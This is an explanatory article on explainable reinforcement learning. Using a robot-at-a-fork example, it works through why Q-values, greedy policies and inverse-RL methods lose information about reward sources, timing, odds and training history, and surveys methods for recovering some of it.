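# Why reinforcement learning policies discard the qualitative content of training experience, and how to recover it

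## Q-values, greedy policies and the record of training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. The agent can perform well without providing any explanation for its actions, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning developed in response to this problem. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. The problem begins with what the agent ordinarily computes from its experience and what it keeps.

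### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each discrete time step, the agent observes a state *s* (such as a grid position or a camera image) and picks an action *a*. One step later, it receives a reward *r* and enters a new state *s′*. The probabilities of each reward and new state are fixed and depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

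The reward is a single number. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states the assumption behind this as a hypothesis that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. The reward therefore omits some qualitative detail even before learning starts. If falling down the stairs and hitting a wall both give a reward of −10, only the state can show which occurred.

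What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards from now on with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward on step *k* is multiplied by γ to the power *k*−1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step, 8.1 on the third and about 5.90 on the sixth. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

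A policy is the rule by which the agent selects actions, either one action for each state or a probability for each action. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

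The maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available in the next state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

### A fork with stairs

Suppose that a robot stands at a fork. The short route ends on its third step, at the goal (+10) with probability 0.8 or down a flight of stairs (−10) with probability 0.2. The long route reaches the goal (+10) for certain on its sixth step. All endings are final, every other step earns zero, and γ is 0.9. The two Q-values at the fork are then:

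Q(short) = 0.9² × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 0.81 × 6 = 4.86

Q(long) = 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90

From the first cell of the long route, the robot can go on or step back to the fork. Going on is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 and stepping back is worth 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31, so a well-trained robot goes on.

The greedy policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state. At the fork, it picks the long route. Someone who expected the short route and looks to the Q-values for an explanation will find only that 5.90 exceeds 4.86. Those two numbers don't show how much the choice depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.8, the values would be 3.84 for the short route and 3.28 for the long one, so the robot would take the short route and risk the stairs.

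Q-values are convenient because an agent can choose an action just by comparing them. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes them as a cache of look-ahead searches, which lets an agent with the optimal values choose optimally without knowing which states come next or how the environment works. This also makes the agent's choices hard to explain, because an explanation would need that knowledge.

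### How Q-learning arrives at the numbers

The robot does not start out with the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. It has to estimate Q-values from experience, and the classic method is Q-learning. After each transition, a record of the form (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm makes one correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just observed and its old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the update adds to the old estimate.

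In the last cell of the short route, the true value of stepping forward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. With α = 0.1, a fall lowers an estimate of 6 to 6 + 0.1 × (−10 − 6) = 4.4, while reaching the goal raises it to 6.4. Falls are a quarter as common as arrivals but change the estimate four times as much, so on average the corrections cancel and the estimate stays near 6. The estimate doesn't show which part of it came from a fall.

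One cell further back, at the fork, the first step of the short route earns a reward of zero, so its update uses only the best value in the next cell, 5.4, discounted to 4.86. The −10 penalty for the stairs affects this update only through that value, after being discounted twice and combined with the reward for the goal.

The robot must sometimes take the short route during training to learn about the stairs, so Q-learning agents explore by sometimes picking actions that appear inferior. Once training ends and the policy becomes greedy, the robot stops visiting the stairs. The algorithm also no longer needs a transition after the update. Some agents keep past transitions for a while in a replay buffer, a store of limited size from which they learn repeatedly, but the buffer is meant to make learning more efficient and need not outlast the training run. In large problems, a neural network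 replaces the table of Q-values, as in the deep Q-network (DQN), and the update adjusts the network's weights.

### Agents that learn the policy directly

Many agents are trained with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and never compare Q-values. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI, introduced a widely used method of this kind, proximal policy optimization (PPO). A network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. The advantage measures how much better or worse than expected an action turned out. In its simplest form, it is the return that followed the action minus V(s), a learned estimate of the return from state *s* under the current policy. PPO also limits each update by removing the incentive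 to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent.

Suppose an untrained policy takes each route half the time at the fork, so V(fork) is about 5.38. A short run that reaches the goal has an advantage of 8.1 − 5.38 = 2.72, and one that ends on the stairs has an advantage of −8.1 − 5.38 = −13.48. Weighted by their probabilities, these average −0.52, compared with +0.52 for the long route. The probability of the short route therefore shrinks over successive batches. The finished policy takes the long route nearly always, but it doesn't contain the Q-values of the short and long routes, 4.86 and 5.90.

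V(s) serves only to train the policy, and engineers can discard it afterwards. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, observed that people who train language models with PPO usually deploy the policy without saving or releasing the value network. When Liu and colleagues kept the network and used it to guide a search over possible continuations, their success rate at steering text towards positive sentiment was 34 percentage points higher than when they sampled from the policy alone. The value network evidently held useful information, though how much must vary with the task. In the *VinePPO* (2024) experiments with language models on reasoning problems, PPO's value network ranked candidate actions at close to chance level for most of training. Even an accurate V(s) would be one number per state, the same kind of summary as a Q-value.

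### What goes missing

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) state in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the "why" behind decisions disappears during learning, as the policy converges. At most, the agent ends up with a ranking of actions, or with values attached to them, but no information about why the ranking holds or how it came about. They add that delayed reward makes the problem worse, since a decisive action, such as the first step at the fork, may earn no reward of its own.

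Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022) argue in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that the loss occurs because training does not preserve the relationship between an estimated value and the actual rewards that made it high or low. In the journal version, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) write that agents "discard the qualitative features of their training" because the Q-value (which they denote V(s, a)) compresses future experience into one real number, and the policy needs nothing else. They give the example of a robot that receives a penalty near some stairs and learns to go another way. Afterwards, the only explanation available from its policy is that some actions have lower expected value than others.

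These arguments rest on the form of the algorithm rather than on measurements, and they fit best where an agent acts by comparing Q-values. The agent in the 2022 version was an actor-critic, which has a policy and a separate value estimate, trained with PPO, so "take the action with the highest value" does not literally describe how it acts. The diagnosis still holds, since a policy alone contains less information than a table of Q-values. But both versions also claim that the policy is "devoid of any information from which to construct an explanation" beyond lower expected value, which seems too strong. Anyone with a simulator can run the policy and see where it goes, as Alabdulkarim and colleagues do in one step of their method.

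Watching the agent has limits of its own, however. Sequeira and Gervasio trained several agents on a version of the video game Frogger, in which frogs must cross a road and then a river. One of them received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, where the normal penalty was 200. In 2,000 test games after training it never died there once. It lost all 6,000 of its lives to cars or to the limit on moves, and it never got past the first level. A spectator of those games would see no frog drown, although the penalty for drowning was the designers' main intervention. (They also started this agent from lower initial Q-values, so the penalty was not the only difference.)

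"Qualitative content" here means five things that go into numbers such as 4.86 and 5.90 and that nobody can read back out of them:

1. Which reward sources mattered. A reward source is a kind of event or object that produces reward or penalty; at the fork these are the goal and the stairs.
2. Which states the agent expected to pass through, whether the cells beside the stairs or those of the detour.
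3. When the rewards would come, on the third step or on the sixth.
4. How likely each outcome was: four chances in five of the goal on the short route, certainty on the long one.
5. Which experiences taught it, meaning the particular falls and arrivals that moved the estimates.

Sources, states, timing and odds all describe the future under a given policy, so someone with a perfect model of the building could work them out without knowing the robot's history. No model of the building contains the robot's past falls and arrivals, and the same two Q-values could have come from ten falls or ten thousand.

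### Where information can survive

A trained agent leaves up to four things behind in which some of this content may persist.

An agent's Q-function, if it has one, covers every state, not just the fork. Its values rise from 4.86 to 5.4 to 6 along the short route, and from 5.90 to 10 just before the goal along the long route. A cell one step from the goal should be worth 10, so a reader who compares the two final cells can tell that something is wrong with the short route, but cannot tell from the values what it is.

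The policy contains less information than the Q-values, only the chosen action or the action probabilities. For an agent trained with PPO, the policy may be all that anyone keeps.

Network weights are harder to judge because the inner layers of a deep network can carry distinctions that its output merges into one number. Saulières lists the analysis of these inner representations in deep Q-networks as a separate line of research. For PPO, Schulman and colleagues allow the policy and the value estimate to share layers. When they do, deleting the value output leaves in place the layers it helped to shape.

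Training logs can hold the most information about training, if they exist. PPO as published collects a batch of experience, trains on it for several passes and then collects a fresh one, so a lasting log exists only if someone chooses to save it. The log can be small. In Sequeira and Gervasio's approach, the agent counts how often it visited each state, how often it took each action there, and how often each next state followed. If the counts for the last cell of the short route are 50 attempts and 10 falls, then 10/50 recovers the 0.2 probability of falling that was included in the Q-value.

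Such counters are a training-time record, extra information that someone saves, or a model learns, while the agent trains. Another example is the influence predictors of Alabdulkarim and colleagues, models trained beside the policy to estimate each reward source's influence in each state. A post-hoc explanation starts from the finished agent, without such a record. The literature does not draw this line consistently. Saulières counts any explanation generated after the learning phase as post-hoc, whether or not the policy is itself interpretable, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues apply the term to their own explanations, which require models trained alongside the agent. For lost content, the relevant distinction is whether the information was gathered during or after training, regardless of when the user receives the explanation.

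Sequeira and Gervasio point out that data gathered during training can capture difficulties that the learned policy no longer shows, while data gathered afterwards represent that policy more closely. At the fork, a counter started after training would record the robot taking the long route, with no falls. If the counter ran from the start of training, it would include the falls, but also many moves by an early, clumsy policy that the robot has since abandoned.

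## What one number leaves out of an agent's expected future

A Q-value is an average of discounted totals, so it involves several additions at once. They are easier to see with the expected return written out in full:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(τ) × [ Σ γᵏ⁻¹ × ( Σ rᵢ(τ, k) ) ]

Here τ is a rollout that may follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, P(τ) is its probability, and rᵢ(τ, k) is the reward that source *i* produces on step *k*. The outer sum runs over chance outcomes, the middle one over time steps and the inner one over reward sources. Grouping the same terms by where the agent is gives a sum over states:

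Q(s, a) = Σ H(x, b) × r(x, b)

H(x, b) is the discounted number of times the agent expects to take action *b* in state *x*, and r(x, b) is the average immediate reward for doing so.

For the robot at the fork, with γ still 0.9, the goal worth 10 and the stairs −10, the two Q-values split up like this:

| Split by | Short route (4.86) | Long route (5.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward source | goal 6.48, stairs −1.62 | goal 5.90 |
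| Time step | 0, 0, 4.86 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5.90 |
| Chance outcome | 0.8 × 8.1 and 0.2 × (−8.1) | 1 × 5.90 |
| State | last cell, 0.81 visits × 6 | last cell, 0.59 visits × 10 |

The parts in each row add up to 4.86, but the total doesn't determine the parts, because infinitely many lists of numbers have that sum. The rows for source and chance look alike only because each ending here has a single source. If the robot also passed a charging point worth +1 on every run, the charging point would be a separate source but not a separate outcome.

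### Two buildings with the same Q-table

Suppose a second building has the same layout but no stairs, and its short route ends on the third step with a guaranteed reward of 6. The last step of the short route is then worth 6, as it was in the building with stairs. The Bellman equation uses only the expected reward and the expected value of what follows. Nothing follows the last step in either building, so only its expected reward can affect the table.

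Working backwards gives the other values, which in both buildings are 4.86, 5.4 and 6 along the short route and 5.90, 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 along the long route. The values for turning round also match. For example, stepping back from the last short cell is worth 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86 with or without stairs. Because the two tables and their greedy policies are identical, nobody can tell from them which building has stairs.

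This holds for exact values. With a fixed learning rate, the last cell's estimate keeps changing with each fall or arrival in the building with stairs, while in the other building it climbs to 6 and stays there. Someone who watched the training could therefore tell the buildings apart, but the saved table has only one number near 6 for that cell. A value of 5.8 could come from a recent fall or from training that stopped a little early.

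The timing of rewards disappears in the same way. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the discounted rewards on the first five steps are:

Down: 0 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52

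Up: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 3.26 = 3.26

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone prefers the coins only because three of the four come sooner than the chest. This fully explains its choice, but it can't be worked out from the values 3.52 and 3.26. A single coin worth 3.71 points on the second step would also give 3.52. Towers and colleagues note that the step-by-step rewards always add up to the Q-value but can't be recovered from it.

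### The impossibility theorem

The two buildings show that a Q-table can hide the source of a reward. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues more broadly that no post-hoc method can recover an action's intended outcome, meaning the states that the agent expects to reach by taking it, from an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning. The paper aims to explain actions by these outcomes. According to its Theorem 1, the values are too ambiguous for any post-hoc interpretation wherever more than one optimal policy exists.

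The proof is an example with two decisions and no discounting. From the starting state, the agent moves to an upper or a lower node and receives no reward. At the upper node, going up gives a reward of 2 and going down gives 1. At the lower node, the rewards are reversed. The best plan that begins with "up" is therefore up, up, and the best plan that begins with "down" is down, down. Both plans give a total reward of 2, so both first actions have a Q-value of 2, and the starting state has a value of 2 whichever plan the agent follows. Nobody can infer from that value which path the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues add that the problem is worse in longer chains, because many different later states can contribute to the same value. They conclude that a question such as "which future states would change if the agent picked the other action?" has no answer after training.

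The example is correct, but the conclusion goes well beyond it. The example depends on a tie between optimal policies, and the fork has no tie, since 5.90 exceeds 4.86. Ties do occur in practice. Yau and colleagues found one in Taxi, a small grid world where a cab drives a passenger to a destination. The agent's best and second-best actions led to different but equally good routes. Even then, a finished agent has some rule for breaking ties, and anyone who knows the rule can use it to work out the agent's expected future. If the agent picks at random between "up" and "down", it will take each path half the time.

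The proof also assumes that the reader sees only one value. A reader who has all the Q-values in the example and knows where each action leads can answer the supposedly unanswerable question. After "up", the agent will be at the upper node, where it will go up because 2 is greater than 1. After "down", it will be at the lower node, where it will go down.

The same procedure works at the fork. The reader starts with the short route, picks the best action in each cell, looks up the transition probabilities and multiplies them. In the next cell, going on is worth 5.4 and turning back 5.31, so the robot goes on. In the last cell, going on is worth 6 and turning back 4.86, so it goes on again and reaches the goal with probability 0.8. The discounted visits to the three cells are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. With the whole table and a model of the building, the reader can therefore recover the states, the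 timing and the odds.

Yau and colleagues' argument applies more strongly to someone who has the Q-values but no model. Q-learning never estimates transition probabilities, so the agent can't provide them.

### Recovering rewards from Q-values

A reader with the table and the transition probabilities can also recover rewards, by rearranging the Bellman equation:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of [ max Q(s′, a′) ]

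For the first step of the short route, this gives 4.86 − 0.9 × 5.4 = 0, which is right because that step earns nothing. For the last step, it gives 10 − 0 = 10 on the long route and 6 − 0 = 6 on the short route, in both the building with stairs and the one without. The formula gives the right average in the right cell, but doesn't show how the goal and the stairs contribute to it.

Researchers use this calculation in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from an expert's behaviour. *IQ-Learn* (2021) applied a version of it to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after learning Q-values from ten expert demonstrations. The total rewards it recovered for each episode had a correlation of 0.99 with the true totals. The method needs the next state as well as the current one, so it too relies on some knowledge of the dynamics. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential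 Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) still uses the same subtraction in its last stage, then clips and rescales the results and trains a reward network on them.

The formula's output does not reveal whether the Q-values are wrong. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), any Q-function defines a reward for which it satisfies the Bellman equation (in the smoothed form that IQ-Learn uses). Suppose engineers save the robot's table just after a successful short run has raised the last cell's estimate from 6 to 6.4. The formula then returns 6.4 for the last step and 5.4 − 0.9 × 6.4 = −0.36 for the step before it, a penalty that does not exist in the building.

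Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove exactly what perfect Q-values leave undetermined about the reward when the dynamics are known. If the reward can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, a Q-function determines it only up to "S′-redistribution", which is any change that preserves the expected reward of every state and action. In the building with stairs, the designers could give a reward of 5 for reaching the goal by the short route and 10 for falling down the stairs. Since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, the robot's table would stay the same. A reader with the table and the transition probabilities can work out that one short run in five ends at the foot of the stairs, but not whether the robot's training punished or rewarded the fall.

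A reader can work out the reward for the stairs by assuming that the goal gives a reward of 10 whichever way the robot enters it. Then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2*x* = 6, so the reward for the stairs must be −10. The assumption is plausible for a goal, but it comes from outside the table. It is enough here because only one reward is unknown, and a last step with several possible accidents would still have too many unknowns.

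The hidden split matters only when the dynamics change, because every reward function that fits the table leads to the same optimal behaviour while the building stays the same. If someone polishes the floor and the chance of falling rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the last step is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 under the true rewards. Under the alternative, with 5 for the goal and 10 for the fall, it is worth 7.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old Q-values perfectly can have any expected reward in the new environment. An explanation that gives only the step's original value of 6 therefore provides no guidance about a slippery floor.

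### Recovering the dynamics instead

Engineers usually write the reward function themselves, so a reader of the Q-values often knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. The Q-values then carry some information about where actions lead, but different dynamics can still produce the same values, a problem known as value equivalence. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maze where only the goal gives a reward. Each state's value depends only on its distance from the goal, so a reader cannot tell from the Q-values which of two equally distant cells an action leads to.

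*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) uses the Bellman equation to identify the next state from its value. The first step of the short route earns zero reward and has a Q-value of 4.86, so the next state must have a value of 4.86 / 0.9 = 5.4, and only one cell in the building does. The method assumes that each action has a single, certain result and that no two states share a value. The last step of the short route violates both assumptions because it can lead to the goal or to the foot of the stairs, which both have a value of zero. Even given the step's average reward of 6, the calculation yields only that zero and can't distinguish the two states.

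Letcher and colleagues prove when the answer is unique. In a finite world without chance, the Q-values for almost any single reward function are enough. In a world with chance, they can guarantee a unique answer in general only if the agent was trained on at least as many reward functions, or goals, as there are states. Fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states and whoever is interpreting the Q-values knows which ones. The last short step has two known outcomes, so one reward function is enough to determine their probabilities. If *p* is the probability of reaching the goal, then 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 6, so *p* = 0.8.

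So the 6 in the last cell gives the reader one equation. A reader who knows both rewards can solve it for the odds, and one who knows the odds can solve it for the average reward. A reader who knows neither the rewards nor the odds can't solve it, as in the two-buildings example.

P-learning, a method developed by Letcher and colleagues, worked better in experiments than the theory required. It keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the two are consistent. In FourRooms, a grid world, it recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from an agent trained on one goal. It did the same with four goals when wind pushed the agent about, and with 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm with continuous states, four goals were enough for an accurate model (normalised squared error 0.00012), although the Q-values themselves were rough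 (0.57). Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments, and it does not apply to agents that learn no Q-values, such as policies trained with PPO.

### What a simulator cannot supply

Both kinds of recovery assume that the Q-values describe the environment correctly, but a trained agent's values reflect the data it happened to learn from. Suppose the robot learns repeatedly from a small replay buffer of ten runs along the short route, all of which reached the goal. Ten runs in a row avoid the stairs with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The last cell on that route then gets a value of 10 and the route as a whole gets 8.1, so the robot chooses it over the long route, which has a value of 5.90.

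An engineer who runs this robot a thousand times in an accurate simulator will see it take the short route every time and fall about 200 times. The robot's values don't account for any risk of falling, although its behavior makes it look as if it accepts a one-in-five risk to arrive sooner. The engineer might notice that the last cell should be worth 6, not 10. But the reward formula, applied with the true transition probabilities, returns 10, which is also what it would return if falling were as good as reaching the goal.

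Yau and colleagues show a similar discrepancy in blackjack. They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed replay buffer, starting from a hand worth 7 against a dealer's 5. The poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early. Simulating its play with real cards shows where its hands end up, but only the belief map, a record of expected visits built during training, showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust. Yau and colleagues list several other reasons why learned values and simulations disagree, including systematic errors in the learning algorithm and differences between the training and test environments. Such disagreement is a better argument for recording information during training than their theorem, because it can occur even when there are no ties and the reader has the whole table and a perfect simulator.

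It is still not an impossibility result. Letcher and colleagues regard the model that P-learning extracts as one possible version of the agent's beliefs, and show that under similar conditions a unique model exists even for incorrect Q-values. For the lucky robot, the known rewards give 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10, so *p* = 1, and the engineer learns that the robot's values imply zero probability of a fall. In a larger world with random outcomes, the values of an agent trained on one reward function would usually fit many such models. The engineer also cannot tell from *p* = 1 whether the robot had ten lucky runs or ten thousand runs in a building without stairs.

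### Learning the spread of returns

One of the four sums can be undone by changing what the agent learns. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent estimates the whole probability distribution of the return, of which the Q-value is only the mean. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, write the random return as Z(s, a) and give it a Bellman equation of its own:

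Z(s, a) = R + γ Z(S′, A′)

The capital letters stand for random quantities, and the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. In the building with stairs, Z(short) is 8.1 with probability 0.8 and −8.1 with probability 0.2. In the building without stairs, it is 4.86 for certain. This agent's estimates would therefore differ between the two buildings, even though the Q-values are equal.

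Bellemare and colleagues' algorithm, C51, replaces each Q-value with 51 probabilities, one for each of 51 evenly spaced returns between −10 and 10. After a transition, it multiplies the possible returns from the next state by γ and adds the reward. The results rarely fall exactly on the 51 fixed returns, so the algorithm splits each probability between the two nearest ones, then trains the network towards the new distribution. C51 averaged 701 per cent of a human baseline over 57 Atari games, compared with 228 per cent for DQN. (The paper originally reported 1,010 per cent, which the researchers corrected because episodes in one game had run too long.) Learning the extra information slowed training only modestly, to roughly three quarters of DQN's speed.

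Bellemare and colleagues show a moment in Space Invaders when three of the available actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The return distributions for those actions put substantial probability on zero, while those for the safe actions do not. A Q-value would have averaged the returns from losing and surviving into a return that never occurs.

Such distributions can mislead when used as explanations. C51 still chooses the action with the highest mean, so a robot trained this way would avoid the short route because 4.86 is less than 5.90, not because the outcome is uncertain. Some of the spread is also an artefact. Sharing probabilities between neighbouring returns would turn the certain 4.86 in the building without stairs into a mixture of 4.4, 4.8 and 5.2. Bellemare and colleagues often saw smooth, bell-shaped distributions in games without randomness, and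 they suspect this sharing is the cause. Z also describes chance in the environment, not the agent's ignorance of it. After ten lucky runs, the robot's distribution would show no more sign of the stairs than its Q-value did.

The return distribution still contains the other three sums. A return of −8.1 could come from the stairs or from a wet floor with the same penalty of 10, and the distribution would be the same wherever in the building the accident happened. A return of 8.1 could be 10 points on the third step or 8.1 points on the first. The drone's environment is deterministic, so its distributions are single spikes at 3.52 and 3.26 and give no more information than the Q-values. Temporal reward decomposition, a method from Towers and colleagues, predicts the next rewards one by one. It would distinguish the drone's two routes, but for the robot's short route it would give 0, 0, 4.86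 with or without stairs.

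## Why a greedy policy does not reveal what shaped it

A greedy policy keeps only the action with the highest Q-value in each state, not the sizes of the Q-values or the gaps between them. At the fork, the policy takes the long route because the Q-values are 5.90 and 4.86. It would do the same if they were 5.90 and 5.89, or 590 and 486.

The stairs show how much this hides. Suppose that a fall costs *p* points instead of 10. The last step of the short route is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*p*, and the robot chooses the long route when

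0.81 × (8 − 0.2p) < 5.905

This holds for any *p* above 3.55, so a robot that lost 4 points per fall in training makes the same choice at the fork as one that lost a million.

The rest of the policy narrows the range, but only through cells that the trained robot never enters. In the first cell of the short route, turning back is worth 5.31 and going on is worth 0.9 × (8 − 0.2*p*), so the robot turns back once *p* exceeds 10.48. In the last cell, it turns back once *p* exceeds 16.09. Every possible penalty therefore leads to one of four policies:

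| Penalty for a fall | At the fork | First short cell | Last short cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 3.55 | short route | go on | go on |
| 3.55 to 10.48 | long route | go on | go on |
| 10.48 to 16.09 | long route | turn back | go on |
| over 16.09 | long route | turn back | turn back |

The true penalty for falling is 10, but someone with the whole policy can only place it between 3.55 and 10.48. Even that range assumes every other number is known. With no penalty for falling, missed goals alone would make the robot take the long route if it reached the goal on fewer than 72.9 per cent of its short runs.

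### Inferring rewards from a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning offers a formal test of what a policy reveals. Given the complete policy and a perfect model of the environment, which reward functions could have produced it? Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of answers. In the version of their condition that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives, rewards depend only on the current state, so actions differ only in where they lead. A policy π is optimal if, for every state *s* and every alternative action *a*,

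Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s′) is the value of the next state under π. The policy's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because it makes every V(s′) zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 whatever the policy does. Under zero reward, a robot that takes the long route or walks in circles is behaving optimally.

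A stricter test can exclude the zero-reward solution. Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal policy takes every optimal action with some positive probability. An action that the robot never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take, so zero reward no longer fits a robot that always picks the long route. But a trained agent may break ties in favour of one action, so the assumption can fail. Even where it holds, infinitely many reward functions still fit the policy. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number gives another one that fits.

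### Potential-based shaping

A less obvious family of alternatives comes from reward shaping, in which engineers add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, investigated which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer uses a potential function Φ, which assigns an arbitrary number to each state and zero to the states where an episode ends:

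R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof is short. Suppose the agent starts in state *s*, takes action *a* and then passes through s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The additions contribute the following to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same is true of every later potential. Only −Φ(s) survives, so

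Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in state *s* loses the same amount. The ranking of actions stays the same, and so do the gaps between them.

In the fork example, shaping can remove the stairs penalty. Let Φ be −10 in the last cell of the short route and zero everywhere else. Entering that cell then gives a reward of 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and leaving it adds 10, which raises the reward for the goal from 10 to 20 and for the stairs from −10 to 0. The short route is still worth 0.9 × (−9) + 0.81 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0) = 4.86. Someone who inferred these rewards from the robot's behaviour would conclude that it avoids the last stretch of corridor and is indifferent to falling downstairs.

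Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that apart from positive rescaling, any other addition to the reward may change the optimal policy in some environment. Inferring the reward from a policy in a single known environment is harder than this suggests, because any reward function that gives the same optimal actions in that environment remains possible.

### Which reward changes leave no trace

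Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected from each kind of evidence, assuming unlimited data and known dynamics. Anything computed from the Q-function, including a policy, contains no more information about the reward than the Q-function does. The table applies their results to the fork.

| Evidence | Invisible changes to the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
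| Q-function | S′-redistribution | 5 for the goal and 10 for the stairs, on the short route |
| Boltzmann policy | the above, plus potential-based shaping | −9 for entering the last short cell, 20 for the goal, 0 for the stairs |
| Optimal policy in every state | any change that keeps the same optimal actions | a penalty anywhere between 3.55 and 10.48 |
| Rollouts of the optimal policy | the above, plus most changes in states it never visits | any penalty above 3.55 |

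S′-redistribution preserves each step's average reward, so it does not cover shaping. The shaped rewards above would raise the value of the last short step from 6 to 16, so they can be detected from the Q-function.

A Boltzmann policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β sets how strongly it favours actions with higher Q-values. With β = 1, the robot would take the long route 74 per cent of the time. Anyone who knows β can calculate from that percentage that the two Q-values differ by about 1. The probabilities preserve these differences, which a greedy policy drops, but not the values themselves. Shaping changes the values without changing the differences, so it does not affect the probabilities. A policy trained with PPO need not follow this formula.

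An optimal policy doesn't even show how much worse the other actions are. We can construct another reward function with the same optimal policy by choosing any value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and every other action falls short by any amount. Rollouts show even less, because the trained robot never enters the short route. The rewards there could be almost anything, provided they don't make the route worth entering.

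This ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same building. Explaining the policy is harder, because the alternatives in the table give different reasons for the robot's route.

### What other discount factors and dynamics reveal

Combining evidence from several environments can shrink the set of candidate rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents with entropy regularisation, which are also rewarded for keeping their choices random. As with a Boltzmann policy, these agents' choice probabilities reveal gaps in value. Cao and colleagues proved that two complete policies for the same reward are enough to recover it up to a constant, if the agents have different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics. Their technical condition, "value-distinguishing", requires that no non-constant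 potential for one agent changes the reward in the same way as a non-constant potential for the other.

Varying the discount factor helps because the shaping formula contains γ, so a potential that cancels out at one discount factor doesn't at another. If a new robot is trained on the shaped rewards from the fork with γ = 0.8, the short route is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.64 × 16 = 3.04 and the long route 3.28, so it takes the long one. A robot trained on the true rewards with γ = 0.8 takes the short one, so observing its choice at the fork once rules out the shaped rewards.

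Changing the dynamics exposes other alternatives. On the polished floor, where half of all short runs end in a fall, a robot trained on 5 points for the goal and 10 for the stairs would take the short route, now worth 6.08. A robot trained on the true rewards would avoid it. Changing the discount factor could not separate these two reward functions, because on the original floor both give the last short step an average reward of 6. Polishing the floor could not expose the shaped rewards, because shaping preserves the optimal policy whatever the dynamics. Cao and colleagues can rely on dynamics alone because their reward depends only on the state and action. Here the reward also depends on whether the robot falls, so polishing the floor changes the true average reward of the last short step from 6 to 0.

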